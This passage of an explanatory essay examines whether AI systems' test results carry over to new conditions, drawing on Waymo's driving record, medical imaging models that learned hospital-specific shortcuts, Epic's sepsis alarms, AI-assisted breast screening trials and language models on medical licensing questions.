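Many parents would have driven down that street at 17 mph or faster. Both federal agencies are still investigating, and the NTSB's preliminary account does not include the speed at impact, which is needed to check the claim. Even so, the car's fast braking is a real advantage, including in many situations nobody listed in advance, because it works the same way for anything that comes out from between parked cars, provided the software detects it.

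### What a long record contains

Waymo's 170 million miles amount to about 340 driving lifetimes, by Tesla's estimate of half a million miles per lifetime. If Waymo's cars drive on similar roads, something that happens to a typical driver once in her life should have happened to them hundreds of times. To that extent, a long record already includes unusual events, and a newly licensed driver has no comparable record.

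Waymo's record doesn't cover conditions the company kept its cars out of, however long the record gets. Teoh and colleagues excluded freeways when they compared Waymo's cars with human drivers, although 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in these areas happened on freeways. In 2025, a regulator could therefore have learned very little from the cars' excellent results on city streets about how they would handle a closed freeway lane.

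New cities are a milder change, and Waymo's safety record has carried over to them fairly well. Its driverless service spread from Phoenix to San Francisco and Los Angeles during the study, and it crashed less often than human drivers in all three, by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, though Streetsblog (2026) suggests that inconsistent reporting may explain the low San Francisco figure. In Austin its crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but that is based on two crashes in about half a million miles, and with one fewer it would have been 48% below the human rate. Earlier studies, one from 2017, found reductions of 64% and 55%. Teoh and colleagues conclude that Waymo has maintained its level of safety while expanding, and warn that the results may not apply to places it enters later.

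Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo operates in 15 American cities and prepares each expansion with closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads. Even so, The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars encountering events that "they have no script to handle", and CBS News mentions a power cut in San Francisco during which robotaxis shut down.

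Waymo can also correct its cars after an event faster than any authority could retrain the same number of human drivers. About six weeks after the first known school bus violation, it began installing a correction, and 12 days later all 3,067 affected cars had it. This speed helps only if the correction works, and the ones for school buses and construction zones both needed further work. A correction based on one set of incidents may not fix similar cases, such as a road closure with a different arrangement of cones.

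Before lifting its freeway ban, California's DMV wants evidence that Waymo's cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. It hasn't asked for a lower crash rate or more miles. It will also review Waymo's corrections before it lets the cars back on freeways.

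## Diagnostic models moved to new hospitals

When radiologists change hospitals, no one expects them to relearn how to diagnose pneumonia. A diagnostic model makes a similar move when a hospital buys it from elsewhere, and researchers can measure how well it performs there. An internal test uses new patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data, while external validation uses patients from other hospitals. Comparing the two results shows how the same model's performance changes between hospitals, which crash investigations can't show.

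Most of these studies report the area under the curve, or AUC. The model gives each patient a score. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random scores give about 0.5. The AUC measures only the ranking, but a hospital also needs a cut-off above which the model raises an alarm. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease who score above the cut-off, and specificity is the share of patients without it who score below.

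### Recognising the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained deep learning models on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They used X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana only for testing. The model trained on data from both institutions had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those institutions and 0.815 on patients in Indiana.

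The pneumonia network could use the hospital as a shortcut, because pneumonia was present in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images but only 1.2% of NIH's. A second network, trained only to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two. It detected a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but it could also identify the hospital from most regions of an image without the token.

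A model can score well by identifying only which hospital an image came from. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from NIH. If a model ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, it correctly orders a random pair of one image with pneumonia and one without with probability 0.91 × 0.80, or about 0.73. In another 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital, and random guessing orders half of those correctly. The total is about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tested this rule, which ignores the lungs, and got 0.861.

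They also tested whether the shortcut caused the drop. They built five training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. Each set had 10,000 patients from each hospital, and 5% of all patients in the set had pneumonia.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC at the two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
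| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital's identity helped more, the network did better on the internal test but tended to do worse in Indiana, so a buyer who compared only the internal scores would have chosen the worst model.

The shortcut inflated the figure of 0.931, so the fall to 0.815 exaggerates how much worse the network did in Indiana. Within a single hospital the shortcut is useless, because every image has the same origin. The same network had an AUC of 0.805 on Mount Sinai's patients alone and 0.733 on NIH's, and by that measure it did no worse in Indiana than at home. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the true value there could be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.89. The AUC fell less for networks trained at one hospital. For the one trained at Mount Sinai, it went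 from 0.802 to 0.717 at NIH and to 0.756 in Indiana, and the second of these drops could be chance.

Training at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem either. Mount Sinai's wards and its emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could distinguish their images every time. Pneumonia was more common on the wards than in the emergency department, at 41.1% against 32.8%. Zech and colleagues noticed the difference in scanners only when they went through the images by hand.

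### COVID-19 in the corner of the picture

In the first months of the pandemic, several groups published networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a network with the kind of data those groups had used. All 408 positive images came from an online collection, mostly figures from scientific papers, while the negative images all came from NIH. Any difference between the two sources, medical or not, therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

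When the researchers tested the network on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain, it lost half its predictive performance. They then trained on the Valencia images and tested on the others, expecting a smaller drop because the positives and negatives now came from the same region, but the drop was similar. The Valencia negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, and the two sets covered different periods.

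DeGrave and colleagues mapped the parts of each image that most affected the network's answer. The maps often highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the picture and the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. The researchers then swapped these letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose about a million-fold (an increase of 13.85 in log odds). Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the frame also raised the odds sharply, because patients in the positive images tended to be positioned that way.

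Other explanations fitted less well. Simpler models had the same gap, so the size of the network didn't cause it. The gap also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so a change in what the label meant probably didn't cause it either.

This is good and unusually direct evidence for step 4, because the experimenters changed the irrelevant cue and the diagnosis changed. A radiologist knows that a technician put the letter R there and that it has nothing to do with the virus. She didn't learn this from X-rays. It is the sort of background knowledge that people have, according to step 3.

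However, these were research models, and DeGrave thought it unlikely that hospitals had used them widely, according to University of Washington's *Allen School researchers discover medical AI models rely on shortcuts* (2021). Better data also help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each look for one kind of shortcut. The networks detected that sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, an open dataset that computer scientists assembled, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

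A model can also lose accuracy without being moved to a new hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 model on two sets of X-rays from the same institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the set that ended in February 2021 and 0.67 on the set that ran to January 2022.

### A sepsis alarm that followed the doctors

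In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems sells electronic health record software and offers hospitals a model that uses patients' records to warn of sepsis. The original version was a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of clinical measurements and events and is much simpler than an image network. Epic developed it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

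Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports an AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documentation. It also reports that, at the cut-off the hospital used, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its alarms were correct.

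Part of the gap comes from how each side defined sepsis. One of the researchers says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise. A model can predict billing codes well and still be poor at predicting when a patient falls ill.

The model also treated antibiotics as a warning sign. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model could score well by relying on their suspicions. *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, explains that the Michigan researchers left out scores that came after a clinician had stepped in, which removes that advantage. Doctors everywhere give antibiotics for infections, so unlike the metal token, this shortcut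 could pass an external test at any hospital that didn't exclude the late scores, even though doctors would learn nothing new from the alarm.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external AUCs ranging from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, among nine hospitals in one network, the model did worse where patients had more sepsis, more cancer and more illnesses at once. The researchers suggest that sepsis may be hard to tell apart from the other problems of very sick patients. If so, doctors at those hospitals probably find sepsis harder to recognize too.

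### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new sepsis model, built from decision trees, which each hospital can retrain on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it during 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. They set the cut-off at each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

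| Health system | AUC | Cut-off (out of 100) | Specificity | Encounters with sepsis | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 4.1% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 6.4% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 3.5% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 1.8% | 20% |

Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the results supported the developer's figures. The old model scored only 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients, which rules out easier patients as the explanation. When the researchers counted only the time before a doctor first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the new model's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

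The cut-offs didn't transfer, though. A cut-off of 14 in Michigan served the same purpose as 37 at Emory. With Emory's cut-off, Michigan would have missed more than the planned 40% of cases.

All four systems had retrained the model on their own patients before switching it on, so the study doesn't show how it would do without retraining. The model also can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients, who need help early, made up 30% of the sepsis cases in Michigan, and the AUC leaves them out.

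### When the disease becomes rarer

Label shift can make more of a model's alarms false at a new hospital even if the model ranks patients as well as before. With the earlier example's 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, 69% of alarms are true at a clinic where 20% of patients are ill, but only about 16% are true at a clinic where 2% of patients are ill.

In general, with sensitivity s, specificity c and disease frequency π, the share of true alarms is

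sπ / (sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)).

If only the share of ill patients has changed, the model is easy to correct. The odds of illness are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, at the first clinic and 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204, at the second. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.082, and multiplying the model's odds for each patient by that number corrects them. An alarm with odds of 2.25 to 1 (69%) drops to 0.18 to 1 (about 16%). The AUC stays the same throughout because it compares ill patients with healthy ones regardless of how many there are of each, so a fall in AUC is a sign that something else has changed.

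Several things often change together when a model moves to a new hospital. In the sepsis study, sepsis was rarest at MetroHealth and more than twice as common at Michigan. Yet a larger share of the alarms at MetroHealth were correct, because the model rarely flagged patients there who didn't have sepsis. A hospital that adjusted only for how common sepsis was would have predicted the opposite.

The formula applies to people too. A doctor with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would be wrong about most of the patients she flagged at the second clinic. If she knows that the disease is rare there, she may require stronger evidence before she calls someone ill, as the corrected model does.

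### Breast screening in Sweden and Germany

The best evidence of a model working well in daily use comes from mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each one. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either double reading or reading with AI support. According to Lund University's *AI support breast cancer screening fewer missed cancer cases*, at least one radiologist read every mammogram in the AI group, and the software's risk score determined whether a second did too. The software also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists.

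Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Finding more cancers isn't always good, since some would never have caused harm. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which are those that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one.

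*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI reading was at most 20% worse, and the result narrowly met that standard. The researchers say in Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that the trial wasn't large enough to show that AI reading was better on this measure. Sensitivity was higher with AI, at 80.5% compared with 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

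In Germany, the PRAIM study covered 463,094 women in the national screening programme. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used the AI and 5.7 when they didn't. The radiologists chose when to use the software, so the two groups of women may have differed. MASAI is the stronger study because it was randomised, but PRAIM adds evidence from many more women in routine care.

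Neither study shows how the software would perform alone. If it had learned a bad shortcut, a radiologist might have noticed and overruled it, as a driver does with Tesla's software. In MASAI, though, the software also determined which women's mammograms only one radiologist would read, and nobody corrected those choices. A badly calibrated score could therefore have done harm, though apparently it didn't.

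A British study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, comes closer to testing a model by itself. It compared Google's mammography system with the first radiologist to read each of 115,973 old mammograms from five screening services. The software caught 54.1% of cancers and the radiologist 43.7%. Both figures look low partly because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and counted cancers that appeared long after the mammogram. The specificities were close, at 94.3% for the software and 95.2% for the radiologist. The researchers then ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect anyone's care. The live images differed enough from the old ones that the system's cut-off needed resetting.

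In Norway, models seem to rank mammograms equally well wherever the models were developed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the AUCs that several studies found in the national screening programme. Three commercial models had AUCs of 0.921 to 0.928, and a model trained on the programme's own data had 0.925. If local training helped much here, the local model should have had a clearly higher AUC than the others.

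The newest imaging models are trained on very large collections of images for many tasks at once. No study cited here tests them at hospitals that weren't in their training data. They may transfer to new hospitals better than earlier models do, but the evidence from mammography software doesn't establish that.

### A new scanner or a new version

Even a model that ranks patients well can be disrupted by a change that clinic staff wouldn't consider medical. In an evaluation on Scottish screening records, de Vries and colleagues (2023) found that differences in the mammography equipment or its software changed how many women the model would have recalled for further tests, because its scores shifted while the cut-off stayed the same. A radiologist might notice that the images looked slightly different and carry on.

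Such differences are common. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* collected settings from 498 machines, which were most of those in the British screening programme, and found a range of image processing versions, doses and components. Software versions also changed over time, so a model is likely to be trained on older images than the ones it will read. The audit didn't measure how these differences affected any model's performance.

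Updating the model can have the same effect as updating the scanner. In the Norwegian study, the newer version of a commercial model gave its highest score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, compared with 87.1% for the older version. That is an improvement, but a clinic that sends every top-scoring mammogram to two readers would need to recheck its workload.

A later Scottish study shows other problems that can arise when a tested model enters a clinic. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a trial at the screening service in Aberdeen. An old coding error kept the images of 4,992 women, 29% of the total, from reaching the software. The software left 10.4% of the examinations it received unread because they met its exclusion criteria. Among the 10,889 women in the final analysis, routine screening found 106 cancers, and AI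 helped to find 11 more.

The exclusion criteria, like an operational design domain, limit the conditions in which the model is meant to be used. A model that excludes one mammogram in ten is safer than one that gives unreliable results for them, provided that a person reads the excluded ones. Its accuracy on the rest will be higher than its accuracy on all the mammograms would be.

### What radiologists miss

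Radiologists are a demanding comparison for software, but they also miss cancers. In the Swedish MASAI study, pairs of radiologists reading the same mammogram missed about a quarter of the cancers found during the study period. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites detection rates of 69.9% to 71.7% for double reading in the German programme. The Swedish and German figures are fairly close, which suggests that human performance is reasonably steady across well-run programmes, though the two may not have counted cancers in the same way.

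Many of the missed cancers were not visible on the mammograms. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the mammograms of 119 Swiss women who later had interval cancers and found visible signs in only 37 (31%). These radiologists had a reason to look hard, so some of the signs may have been too faint to act on in routine screening.

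Zech and colleagues point out that radiologists also differ in when they mention a possible pneumonia in a report. They labelled Mount Sinai's images from such reports and counted every mention of a possible pneumonia as a case, which may partly explain why pneumonia looked so common there. So some of the difference between hospitals that misled the network was a difference in what radiologists wrote down.

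Disease frequency also affects people, in a way the formula above leaves out. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) had radiologists read a set of mammograms mixed into their ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare, and also in a session where half the images showed cancer. The radiologists missed a larger share of the cancers when cancer was rare. If only the frequency changes, a fixed model has the same sensitivity in both settings, so its test result carries over in this respect, unlike a person's.

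In the best-known example of a missed finding, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked radiologists to search lung scans for nodules and inserted a picture of a gorilla into one scan. Most didn't notice it. This result counts against a simple version of step 3, on which people can be relied on to spot whatever is out of place. But the task was to find nodules, missing the gorilla didn't put a patient at risk, and a network trained only to find nodules would have no way of reporting a gorilla. The experiment shows that experts can overlook something unexpected while they concentrate on something else, but not that they are worse than software at noticing the unexpected.

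### Why some results carried over

Zech's five training sets come closest to isolating a cause, because the hospitals, the number of images and the type of network were the same each time. When pneumonia was equally common at both training hospitals, the AUC in Indiana matched the internal one. When it was much more common at one than the other, the AUC in Indiana was as much as 0.26 lower. The network failed at the new hospital when its training data offered something easier to learn than the disease, so the failure wasn't inherent to the network.

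The prediction target also mattered. The first Epic model was trained to predict billing codes, partly from doctors' own decisions. Several things changed between the two versions, including the method and the local retraining, so the study can't show how much each change contributed.

Across these studies, the models' rankings of patients held up much better than their cut-offs. The second Epic model and Google's mammography system both ranked patients well in new settings but needed a different cut-off. This is a much less serious weakness than relying on a shortcut, because a hospital can find the right cut-off with a few months of its own data. But it makes a developer's published sensitivity and specificity poor guides to results at a particular hospital.

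A good external result still doesn't prove that a model has learned to recognise the disease. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction in which the X-rays passed through the chest, at hospitals outside their training data, so a shortcut based on either could still work at a new hospital. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes a worse shortcut, in which models for detecting collapsed lungs relied on the chest drain that doctors insert after making the diagnosis. Such a model could do well at every hospital and still miss patients in the emergency department who haven't been treated yet.

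MASAI largely avoids this difficulty because it measured what happened to the women. Whatever cues the software used, screening with it found more cancers and did not increase the number that appeared later. This result is a better reason to trust the software than any AUC, but it applies only to one version, in one country, with radiologists reading every image.

Researchers have studied much less whether radiologists' skill carries over to a new hospital. No study cited here follows the same radiologists from one hospital to another, so the belief that it does rests mainly on long practice. That belief is probably right when the hospitals differ in something as obvious as a letter in the corner of an X-ray.

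Unlike cities that allow robotaxis, hospitals can let a model score their own patients for several months before any doctor sees the results, then compare the scores with the diagnoses. This test would have exposed the weakness of the first Epic model without risk to patients, and a hospital can repeat it whenever the scanner or the software changes.

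## Language models and medical licensing questions

The licensing exam is the cleanest comparison available between doctors and language models because both can answer the same questions. If equal scores mean different things for a doctor and a model, the difference has to come from the candidates.

### How models score

Researchers usually test language models on medical licensing questions with MedQA, a set drawn from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). Most of its 1,273 test questions describe a patient and offer four options for the diagnosis or the next step. In October 2026, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues tested 15 configurations of text-generating models on these questions (*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, 2026). GPT-6.1 Sol answered 96.9% correctly, Gemini 3.8 Flash 96.8% and Claude Sonnet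 5.5 95.1%. Kimi K2.5 scored 94.5% with reasoning switched on and 85.0% with it off.

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, put the human pass mark on medical licensing questions at 60% and an expert's score at 87%. All 14 models they tested passed, including a small one from 2024. But on questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the best model scored 83.8%, below the expert figure of 90%.

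Those human figures come from earlier research. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiology Examination* reports that the 153 physicians who sat a Polish specialist exam in spring 2025 averaged 72.5% on 120 questions, while GPT-5 scored 79.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that four leading models of 2025 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on Japan's national medical exam.

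### What an equal score means

A doctor who correctly answers a question about chest pain has usually also examined patients with chest pain under a senior colleague's supervision. The exam can leave out many of the abilities this work requires because medical training covers them. A model with the same score may or may not have those abilities, so someone has to show that models with high scores also have them.

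As with personality tests, comparing doctors' scores with models' scores requires measurement invariance. Let w be a candidate's ability, x the score and v the group, here doctors or models. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) defines invariance as

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w),

where F is the distribution of scores. Among candidates of equal ability, in other words, doctors and models must get the same spread of scores.

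Suppose, with invented figures, that each unit of clinical ability adds 10 points to an exam score and that familiarity with published questions can add up to 20. If all doctors gain about the same from practice questions, a doctor who beats a colleague by 20 points has about two more units of ability. A model that beats the same colleague by 20 points may also have two more units, or it may have no more ability than the colleague and have gained the extra points from familiarity with the questions.

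Researchers can compare models with human examinees by checking whether both find the same questions hard. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that, on tests in various subjects, models often rank questions by difficulty much as humans do, but the degree of agreement varies widely from test to test. In one study of 1,031 questions from a Brazilian national exam, ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty. No study cited here establishes invariance between doctors and models on a medical licensing exam.

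### What doctors' scores predict

Researchers have compared doctors' exam scores with their patients' later outcomes. Norcini and colleagues (2014), in *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care*, studied doctors who had trained outside the United States. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* summarises the result: doctors with lower USMLE scores had higher mortality among their patients about a decade later. The British study itself links poor exam results to later disciplinary sanctions.

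Norcini's group later analysed nearly 200,000 hospitalisations in Pennsylvania. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 5.5% lower odds of death in hospital. Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* to allow for differences between hospitals. Among 150,907 patients of 1,744 physicians, they found 6% lower odds (95% confidence interval 1% to 11%). About 27 in every 1,000 of these patients died, so the difference is between one and two deaths per 1,000.

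Gray and colleagues (2024) followed 6,898 newly trained hospitalists, doctors who look after inpatients, through 455,120 hospitalisations. Becker's Hospital Review reports that scoring in the top quarter on the certification exam was associated with 8% lower mortality within seven days and 9.3% fewer readmissions. Supervisors' ratings of the same doctors were not associated with either outcome. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which runs the exam, reports a similar link for more than 4,000 hospitalists who took its continuing knowledge assessment, but its summary of the main result gives no effect size (ABIM, 2025).

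These effects are modest, and exam bodies have an interest in finding them. Several researchers on Abulela's team work for the National Board of Medical Examiners, which holds the USMLE data. Researchers also cannot assign exam scores at random, so high scorers may differ in other ways. Still, the link appears in several sets of data, and the evidence for it is firmer than most of the evidence that a driving test predicts crashes.

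The lack of any link with supervisors' ratings is a difficulty for the argument, which relies on supervised practice. But Gray's study compared only doctors who had completed that practice, so it can't show what a high score would mean for a test-taker that hadn't, such as a language model.

*Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) proposes a way to get comparable evidence for models. Each set of test questions would come with explicit claims about what a good score means, and hospitals would check those claims against their patient records. The licensing questions may be of little use for this now, because 11 of Freyer's 15 configurations scored between 94% and 97%, and such small differences between the leading models are hard to correlate with other measures.

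### "None of the other answers"

Researchers can also learn what a score measures by altering the questions but keeping the medicine the same. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. A model that works out the answer from the patient's symptoms should reject the three wrong options and choose the new one.

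| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

These figures come from the paper's table. The paper's text assigns the falls differently among Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o, so the order of those three is uncertain. The individual falls are also imprecise because there were only 68 questions. The confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's fall runs from 2.7 to 18.9 points.

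Defenders of the models can reply that the altered questions are unfair. Many exam questions ask for the best next step, and when the best one is missing, the second best may still look reasonable. The clinician didn't accept the new option as correct in 32 of the 100 questions, so the substitution often changes the question. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) suggests that models pick whichever option is least wrong. This strategy works well in ordinary exams, and teachers encourage students to use it.

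Bedi and colleagues didn't give the altered questions to doctors. *A recent evaluation on the performance of LLMs on radiation oncology physics* (2024) explains why a human comparison is difficult. Its researchers made the same substitution throughout an exam but didn't test people, because a person would soon notice that the answer was always "None of the above". The models couldn't notice this because they received each question separately. It would be fairer to mix a few altered questions into an ordinary exam and give it to both people and models.

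*None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) found a similar fall in models' scores, from 63.2% to 28.5%, and its subtitle refers to "Parallel Patterns between Humans and LLMs". If doctors' scores fall as much, the experiment shows no gap between doctors and models. Without a comparison with doctors, Bedi's result shows only that a model's ordinary score poorly predicts whether it will reject a set of wrong answers. That matters in a clinic, where the right diagnosis may be one nobody has suggested.

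### Missing pictures and shuffled options

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran a wider set of tests at Microsoft Research. They used picture questions from two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA, not from licensing exams. They first removed the pictures, then shuffled the answer options in 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the picture. The table gives the change in each model's score, in percentage points.

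| Model | NEJM, picture removed | JAMA, picture removed | Options shuffled, picture present | Options shuffled, picture removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −13.3 | −3.7 | +4.6 | −5.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −14.9 | −9.9 | +2.9 | −4.0 |
| o3 | −13.9 | −2.1 | +2.3 | −6.3 |
| o4-mini | −9.4 | −2.0 | −3.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | −29.6 | −1.1 | +0.6 | −2.9 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | −7.9 | −5.6 | Not tested | Not tested |

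Gu and colleagues write that leading models change their answers when a prompt is altered in trivial ways. Their shuffling results support this only weakly. When the picture was present, four of the five models did slightly better after the shuffle, and a change of 4.6 points is only eight questions. The consistent losses came when the picture was missing and the models had to guess.

Without the pictures, GPT-5 and o3 answered 37.7% of the 175 questions correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.1% and o4-mini 33.7%, while random guessing would get 20%. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's score fell to exactly 20%, so the original options must have contained useful clues. The models may have remembered these published questions, or learned how question writers choose wrong answers. Experienced exam candidates use such clues too, but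 the researchers tested no doctors.

GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the pictures because it usually declined to answer. A doctor asked to diagnose from a missing scan should also decline, but GPT-4o's score was the lowest in the group.

The most worrying result came from 40 questions in which Gu and colleagues replaced the picture with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, Gemini's from 80.8% to 47.5%, o3's from 76.7% to 52.5% and o4-mini's from 71.7% to 37.5%. GPT-4o's rose from 36.7% to 41.7%. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new pictures may have been harder to read. But many of the models' answers apparently stayed the same when the evidence changed, whereas a doctor's answer has to follow the evidence.

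### Newer models and questions without options

Newer models probably lose less accuracy. In Bedi's experiment, the two models built to reason before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had the smallest drops. Gu and colleagues also found that performance under stress improved modestly from one generation to the next. No study cited here repeats either experiment on the leading models of late 2026.

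Nananukul and Kejriwal tested models from 2026 with a different alteration. They removed the answer options and had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judge whether each written answer matched the official one. Across 12 models and three sets of questions, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Every model's accuracy fell by at least about 24 percentage points. The two models trained specially for medicine, MedGemma 4B and MedGemma 27B, had the largest drops, at 40.0 and 37.6 points.

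Much of this steep drop in scores may come from the questions themselves. A question that asks "which of the following" depends on its options to narrow it down. Without them, several answers may be medically sound while only one matches the key. An independent expert agreed with 49 of 50 of the judge's verdicts, which shows that the marking followed the key but not that the key was the only good answer. Doctors would surely lose points too, but nobody measured how many.

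Comparing the models with each other avoids this problem because they all faced the same questions. Larger models beat smaller ones from the same company by 10.1 points with the answer options and by 13.4 without them. The multiple-choice format therefore made the gap between them look smaller than it was.

The same study also tested for memorised questions by showing each model only the answer options and asking it to reconstruct the question. Qwen 3.7 Plus reconstructed 26.8% of the questions and GPT-5.6 Luna 25.9%. A model can sometimes infer a question from distinctive options, so this doesn't prove memorisation. Models scored 7.4 points higher on the questions they could reconstruct, but most of their correct answers were to questions they couldn't. Memorisation may inflate the scores somewhat, but it doesn't fully account for them.

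Changing how a case is presented can also affect a model's answers. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) added distracting or contradictory material to cases given to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max. Contradictions led GPT-5 to abandon a correct judgement in 5 of 40 cases where the other three models did not change theirs. All four kept their judgements of which case was more urgent about 95% of the time. How much the added material hurt performance depended on the model and the task, which an overall exam score would not show.

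### When patients ask the questions

An exam question gives the candidate a summary of the patient. Somebody has already asked about the pain, noticed the stiff neck and left out the irrelevant details. Doctors learn to do this in supervised practice, but a chatbot depends on what its user chooses to type.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) at the University of Oxford tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, with answers ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever sources they liked.

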